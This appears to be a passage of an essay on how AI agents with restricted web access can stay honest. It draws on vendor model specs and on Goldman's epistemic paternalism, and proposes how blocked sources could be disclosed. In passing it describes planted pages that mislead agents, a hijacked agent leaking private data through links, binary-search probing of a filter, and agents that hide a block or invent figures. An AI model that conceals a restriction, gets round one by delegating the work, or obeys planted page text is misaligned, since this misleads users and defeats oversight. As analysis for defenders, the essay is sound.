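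The honesty rules in OpenAI's Model Spec offer the customer some protection. Under the February 2025 version, deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding was a form of lying. But Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules against lying and on taking an objective point of view as user-level defaults, which a developer could explicitly override. In August 2026 OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the October version says models should be truthful about what they know, do and are uncertain about.

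Models must also give full and accurate answers when asked how they used context, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). OpenAI wrote that rule mainly for memories and past conversations, but it would make little sense for a model to be open about those and evasive about which sites it could search. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

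Another new rule prohibits models from getting around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly. A restricted assistant therefore shouldn't fetch the forum thread from an archive or ask another agent to read it, but it can tell the customer that it wasn't allowed to read the forum.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lets operators, the companies that build products on Claude, restrict what it discusses if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason, even an unstated one. An airline might forbid its assistant to discuss the weather, for instance, so that passengers don't mistake a remark for a forecast of delays. But whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere.

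Anthropic also counts selective emphasis and misleading but technically true statements as deception. If Claude knew that it couldn't open any complaints site, saying "I found no complaints" would probably be deceptive. Claude may keep an operator's instructions confidential but shouldn't deny having any. It should give balanced information on contested political questions by default, though operators can adjust this. It should treat instructions in search results and documents as information, not commands, and be sceptical of unreliable websites.

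Both companies' rules depend on what information the model has, so they can't help if the broker's search tool removes the forum from the results before Claude or GPT receives them.

### Goldman's argument from the courtroom

Some restrictions might leave the user with more accurate beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman defended that possibility in his 1991 article *Epistemic Paternalism*, using the rules of evidence as his main example. A US judge can keep relevant evidence from a jury if the risk of prejudicing or misleading the jurors substantially outweighs its value. Jurors who hear about a defendant's old convictions, for example, may convict because they dislike the defendant.

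Goldman argued that a court can be justified in withholding relevant evidence if doing so leads to more true verdicts. He was arguing against the principle that anyone who controls the evidence should hand over all the relevant evidence. That principle is sound for an ideal reasoner, because, as the statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967, free evidence never makes such a reasoner's decisions worse on average. But real jurors can give evidence far too much weight.

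Agents misjudge evidence too. Suppose an agent answers correctly with probability a without a certain page. If the page is true, reading it raises that probability to b, and if the page is false, reading it lowers the probability to c. If r is the chance that the page is false, blocking it produces more correct answers when

r × (a − c) > (1 − r) × (b − a).

Suppose a model answers correctly 70% of the time without a page, 90% after reading a true page and 40% after reading a false one. Blocking the page then helps only if it is more than 40% likely to be false. If a more sceptical model is still right 65% of the time after reading a false page, the threshold rises to 80%. So the case for blocking pages gets weaker as models get better at judging them, provided they don't start rejecting true ones too.

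Planted pages fool some models much more easily than others, so a blocklist that makes one model more accurate may only take useful pages away from another. By Goldman's argument, a developer could easily justify blocking a site that mostly publishes fabrications. Blocking the complaints forum would be much harder to justify, and the Grok instruction harder still, because it excluded pages for their conclusions, with no evidence that such pages were more often false.

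Unlike a court, which can't retry a case with the excluded evidence put back, a developer can run the same questions with and without a block and count the correct answers. Anyone who defends a restriction on Goldman's grounds should therefore be able to produce that comparison.

### Who decides, and did the user agree?

Even a restriction that improves accuracy on average lets someone else decide what the user finds out. A judge has no stake in the verdict, applies published rules and hears both sides argue about the evidence, and a higher court can review the decision. The broker, however, may earn a commission on plan A. If the broker blocks the forum and says this protects customers from unreliable stories, the customer can't check the broker's motive or appeal the decision.

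Goldman's definition covers only people who withhold information to make their audience's beliefs more accurate, so a broker protecting a commission couldn't use his argument. But both motives can produce the same blocklist, and the broker may not be honest about which one applies.

Jurors also decide what happens to someone else, whereas the insurance customer will bear the cost of a bad plan. That is a strong reason to let the customer judge the evidence. The comparison with a jury fits better when an agent's decision affects a third person. For example, few people would call it dishonest for an employer to hide applicants' ages and photographs from an agent that screens CVs.

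Consent removes much of the objection, since a user who writes their own allowlist has deceived nobody. The user doesn't have to approve every blocked page, and requiring that would bring back the problem of people clicking through requests without reading them. Most people accept a spam filter without studying its rules, partly because they can open the spam folder when an expected message doesn't arrive. The broker's customers haven't agreed to a filter and have no similar way to see what it blocked.

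### When a page doesn't load

Even an honest model can report a gap in its sources only if it can detect the gap. Anthropic's fetch tool returns one error code when a developer's rules forbid an address and another when the page fails to load, so the model can tell the two apart. But a search tool with a blocklist leaves blocked sites out of its results, and the model may have no sign that anything was removed.

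There is little direct evidence on how often agents tell the user when sources are missing. The best indirect evidence is *LiveBrowseComp*, where agents did worse with the supporting pages removed than with no tools. The agents weren't told that pages were missing, so the experiment shows that they are poor at detecting a gap, but not that they would hide one they knew about.

There is also some pressure to answer anyway, because a customer may well prefer a confident recommendation to an honest statement that the assistant couldn't check. The chatbots in NewsGuard's audits had stopped declining questions by August 2025.

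Researchers could run a better experiment fairly cheaply by blocking one important site and giving some agents a clear error and others no sign of the block. They could then count how many agents report the missing information, omit it without saying so, or invent a figure. Comparing the two groups would distinguish models that conceal a restriction from models that never learned of it.

### What an honest restriction would require

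The broker's assistant should tell the customer what kind of source it couldn't read and how that affects the answer. For example, it could say, "I couldn't open complaint forums or the regulator's site, so I haven't checked how often these insurers refuse claims." The customer then knows what to look up, which they wouldn't if the assistant said only that "some sources were unavailable". The assistant only needs to mention gaps that could change the recommendation, not every blocked advert.

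The assistant should also be less confident, and sometimes it is easy to work out how much less. Suppose 30% of insurers refuse claims unfairly, and an unrestricted search finds serious complaints about 90% of those and 20% of the others. If the search finds none, the chance that this insurer is unfair drops from 30% to about 5%. If the assistant couldn't open any site with complaints, finding none is no evidence, so the chance is still 30%, and an assistant that forgot about the block would wrongly put it at about 5%.

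Finally, the customer should be able to see the page for themselves. For an ordinary complaints site, a plain link is enough. A link to a page a filter has flagged as hostile needs a warning, because a scam can fool people too. The link should be the original address from the search results, since a hijacked agent could add the customer's private data to a link it wrote itself.

All this requires the program to disclose what it has removed, either to the model or directly to the user. A fixed notice from the program, such as "this assistant searches only these three sites", is the most dependable because it doesn't rely on the model to keep track of the restriction and disclose it.

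### Does disclosure help attackers?

A developer might object that an attacker can read these notices too. Suppose one sentence on a page of 64 sentences triggers the filter. An attacker who learns only whether the filter blocked the page can find that sentence in six attempts by testing half of the remaining candidates each time. A notice that quoted the sentence would reveal it after one attempt.

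That is a good reason to keep the filter's exact rules, scores and matched phrases secret, but a weak reason to hide that the filter blocked something. An attacker who can use the product can usually find out anyway by putting a harmless invented fact on the page and asking the agent about it. Secrecy matters more when the attacker can't run the agent, as with a company's internal assistant. Even then, the assistant could tell the employee who gave it the task about the block without mentioning it in any reply to the stranger who sent the page.

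Keeping a list of approved sites secret adds very little security, because the program refuses every other address whether or not an attacker has read the list. But publishing the list shows an attacker which sites are worth hacking or posting on, so a company with sensitive data might name only the categories. The broker could tell customers "insurers' own sites only" without giving an attacker anything useful.
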